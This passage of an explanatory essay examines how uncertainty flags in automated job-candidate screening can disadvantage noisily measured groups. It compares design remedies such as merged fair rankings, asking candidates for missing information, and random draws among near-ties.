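| Share whose test score is above 75 | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| Share whose estimated ability is above 75 | 4.7% | 1.7% |

*Statistical Discrimination in Labor Markets* calls the risk discount "second moment" discrimination because it concerns the spread of ability within a group rather than the average.

The last two rows show that which group loses out depends on whether anyone corrects for the noise. If software ranks people by their raw scores, luck lifts more people from the noisily measured group above a high cut-off. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* finds that the precisely measured group then gets too few places, as long as fewer than half of all applicants are selected. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) describes earlier work which found that a decision-maker who corrects for noise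 selects too few people from the noisily measured group.

An uncertainty display gives the recruiter the information she needs to make this correction. Ben could then lose a place that his uncorrected score would have earned him, even if she has no prejudice and doesn't mind risk. She would be right to lower her estimate, but she would reject some able candidates along with those who scored well by luck.

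Aigner and Cain themselves doubted that risk aversion explains much of the pay gap between Black and white workers. They argued that large firms can absorb the occasional bad hire, that less risk-averse employers would bid up the wages of undervalued workers, and that a large wage discount would create demand for better tests. Only some of this reasoning applies to screening. A firm can offset the risk of hiring someone by paying a lower wage, but it has no similar adjustment to make when deciding whether to shortlist Ben.

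The economic argument also assumes that the employer has to decide on the score alone, but a recruiter can read the CV. Reading Ben's risks only half a minute of her time, and a bad hire could only happen much later, after interviews have removed some of the doubt. So although caution makes sense for the final decision, it is a poor reason to skip his CV.

### Tests with people

No published experiment seems to have shown recruiters the same candidates with and without an uncertainty mark. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing whether uncertainty displays affect groups differently. People in its experiments made decisions with the help of sets of possible answers, which led to unequal results between groups. Making the sets equally likely to contain the right answer for every group increased the inequality.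 Inequality was lower when the sets were the same size for each group.

A likely reason is that the model needs longer lists of possible answers to be equally reliable for a group that is harder to predict, and longer lists are less helpful. Similarly, a screen could correctly place Ana between 4th and 10th and Ben between 4th and 60th. Both ranges might be equally reliable, but the recruiter would learn much less about Ben.

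Unfairness can also begin before anyone judges the evidence. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a 2016 study by Bartos and others in which hiring managers paid less attention to CVs with Roma-sounding names. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) describes a simulated hiring experiment. In one version, evaluators start with limited information about a candidate and can choose to get more before judging whether the candidate is above a set standard. In another, they have to view all five pieces of information. Comparing the two versions can therefore distinguish between judging the same evidence differently and gathering less evidence about some people. Adding an uncertainty mark to some candidates in this experiment would show whether the mark prompts evaluators to look further.

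Trials with real applicants raise an ethical problem. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reports a field experiment in college admissions, rules out showing staff a less favourable score for some applicants because this would knowingly disadvantage them. False uncertainty marks could also disadvantage real job candidates. Researchers could instead use invented applications, or choose at random which recruiters see genuine marks.

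### Five ways to handle the doubt

| Design | How it might affect Ben | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate list of uncertain candidates | The recruiter knows whom to check, but may blame him for the doubt | Comments from one workshop |
| One merged list | He may move up without a label, but nothing prompts her to check him | Simulations and past records |
| Wording that assigns the doubt to the software | She may be less likely to hold it against him | Measured for medical answers, not for judgements of people |
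| Request for the missing information | He can settle the doubt himself | Models using lending and admissions data |
| Random choice among near-ties | He has a chance even if she prefers safer candidates | Mathematical models and simulations |

The effects of a separate list or careful wording on error rates depend on how recruiters react, so measuring them requires a trial. A merged list is easier to model. Rastogi and Joachims propose one called *Equal-Opportunity Ranking*, which keeps each group in its existing order and fills each place from the group that would keep the share of suitable people found so far most nearly equal across groups.

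The table below shows the results of this method and four others for the college example, assuming staff read down the list until they fill the 500 places. The error rate is the share of qualified people whose applications staff never reach.

| Order of the list | Applications read | Qualified majority applicants missed | Qualified minority applicants missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 560 | 49% | 100% |
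| In proportion to group size | 650 | 51% | 95% |
| Random draw using each person's probability | 720 | 51% | 94% |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,300 | 58% | 58% |
| Completely random | 5,040 | 58% | 58% |

Reserving places in proportion to group size hardly helps, because staff still have to guess which minority applicants are qualified. Equal-Opportunity Ranking equalises the error rates, but staff read more than twice as many applications as with the ordinary ranking. If staff read a fixed number of applications instead, they find fewer suitable people. In another of Rastogi and Joachims' examples, a reader who examines only four candidates finds an average of 3.0 suitable people instead of 3.3.

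In 100 simulations with a large difference in uncertainty between two groups, the method kept about 86 per cent of the ordinary ranking's advantage over a random order. The gap between the groups, added up over every place in the list, fell from 15.4 to 1.1. The gap also stayed close to zero on US census data, where the task was to find people with incomes above $50,000 and the right answers were known.

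These results assume that probabilities are accurate within each group and that readers always recognise a suitable person. Employers can't confirm the first assumption, and the second is unrealistic. If readers reach 42 per cent of the qualified people in both groups but recognise 90 per cent of those they reach in one group and 60 per cent in the other, 38 per cent of qualified people succeed in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. To use the method, an employer must also know which group each person belongs to. An employer might define the groups by career path instead of race, but someone would have to decide whether a nurse who has worked as an analyst for a year still counts as a career changer.

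A merged list avoids the blame that the workshop participant feared, but it also removes the prompt to read carefully. Ben might move up to 30th place and still be passed over because the recruiter skims his CV and misses the line about SQL. A short note attributing the uncertainty to the software could restore that prompt, but it might also bring back some of the stigma.

### Asking the candidate

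The recruiter could also resolve the doubt before she compares the candidates. Suppose Ana has a 0.60 chance of being suitable and Ben has a 0.50 chance. Ben's figure is the average of two equally likely cases, 0.80 if he uses SQL every day and 0.20 if he doesn't. If the recruiter has to choose now, she should interview Ana. If she can ask Ben about SQL first, half the time she will learn that his chance is 0.80 and interview him, and otherwise she can still interview Ana at 0.60. The average chance that the person she interviews is suitable then rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Asking would not help if Ben's chance were 0.50 in either case, so a useful display would show which doubts the recruiter could settle by asking a question.

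*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) makes a related argument about lending. When lenders are uncertain, people from groups with lower average repayment are less likely to get loans than equally creditworthy people from other groups. Removing group labels from the data generally doesn't solve this. When lenders are selective, gathering more information can, like affirmative action, raise the chance that creditworthy people from these groups get loans.

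Learning more about candidates takes more effort, so an employer has to decide where to spend it. In *Making the Cut*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) designed algorithms that divide a budget between cheap CV screens and more informative but expensive interviews. In simulations with data from an American graduate programme, the algorithms chose better candidates or used less of the budget than existing practice. Sending Ben a written question would take the recruiter less effort than an interview, though Ben would have to do some of the work.

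### Drawing lots

If the software can't separate some candidates and the recruiter has no time to find out more, she could choose among them at random. Suppose 20 people are practically tied for the last ten places on a shortlist. A random draw would give them all an equal chance, instead of favoring the ten who happen to score slightly higher, with little loss of quality if the scores really are that close.

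The difference between a fixed cut-off and a random draw grows when many employers use the same software. If five firms used it, someone who always fell just below the cut-off would miss all five shortlists. If each firm held a separate draw with even odds, the chance of missing all five would be about 3 per cent. Score banding raised the same question of how to choose among tied applicants. A draw at least prevents recruiters from settling every tie in favour of the candidate who seems less risky.

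But randomness alone doesn't make a ranking fair between groups. *Thompson sampling*, the third method in the table of college applications, randomly labels each person suitable or unsuitable according to their probability of being suitable, then ranks those labelled suitable first. It still misses 94 per cent of the qualified minority applicants, because a person with a 10 per cent chance rarely moves up. In Rastogi and Joachims' simulations, it also lost more than a third of the ordinary ranking's advantage over a random order.

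A draw limited to near-ties would exclude the former nurse if the software consistently scored her too low. To include her, the employer could reserve a few places for a draw among people whose backgrounds are rare in its data. If she were drawn, the recruiter would have to open her CV but could still read it less carefully than the others.
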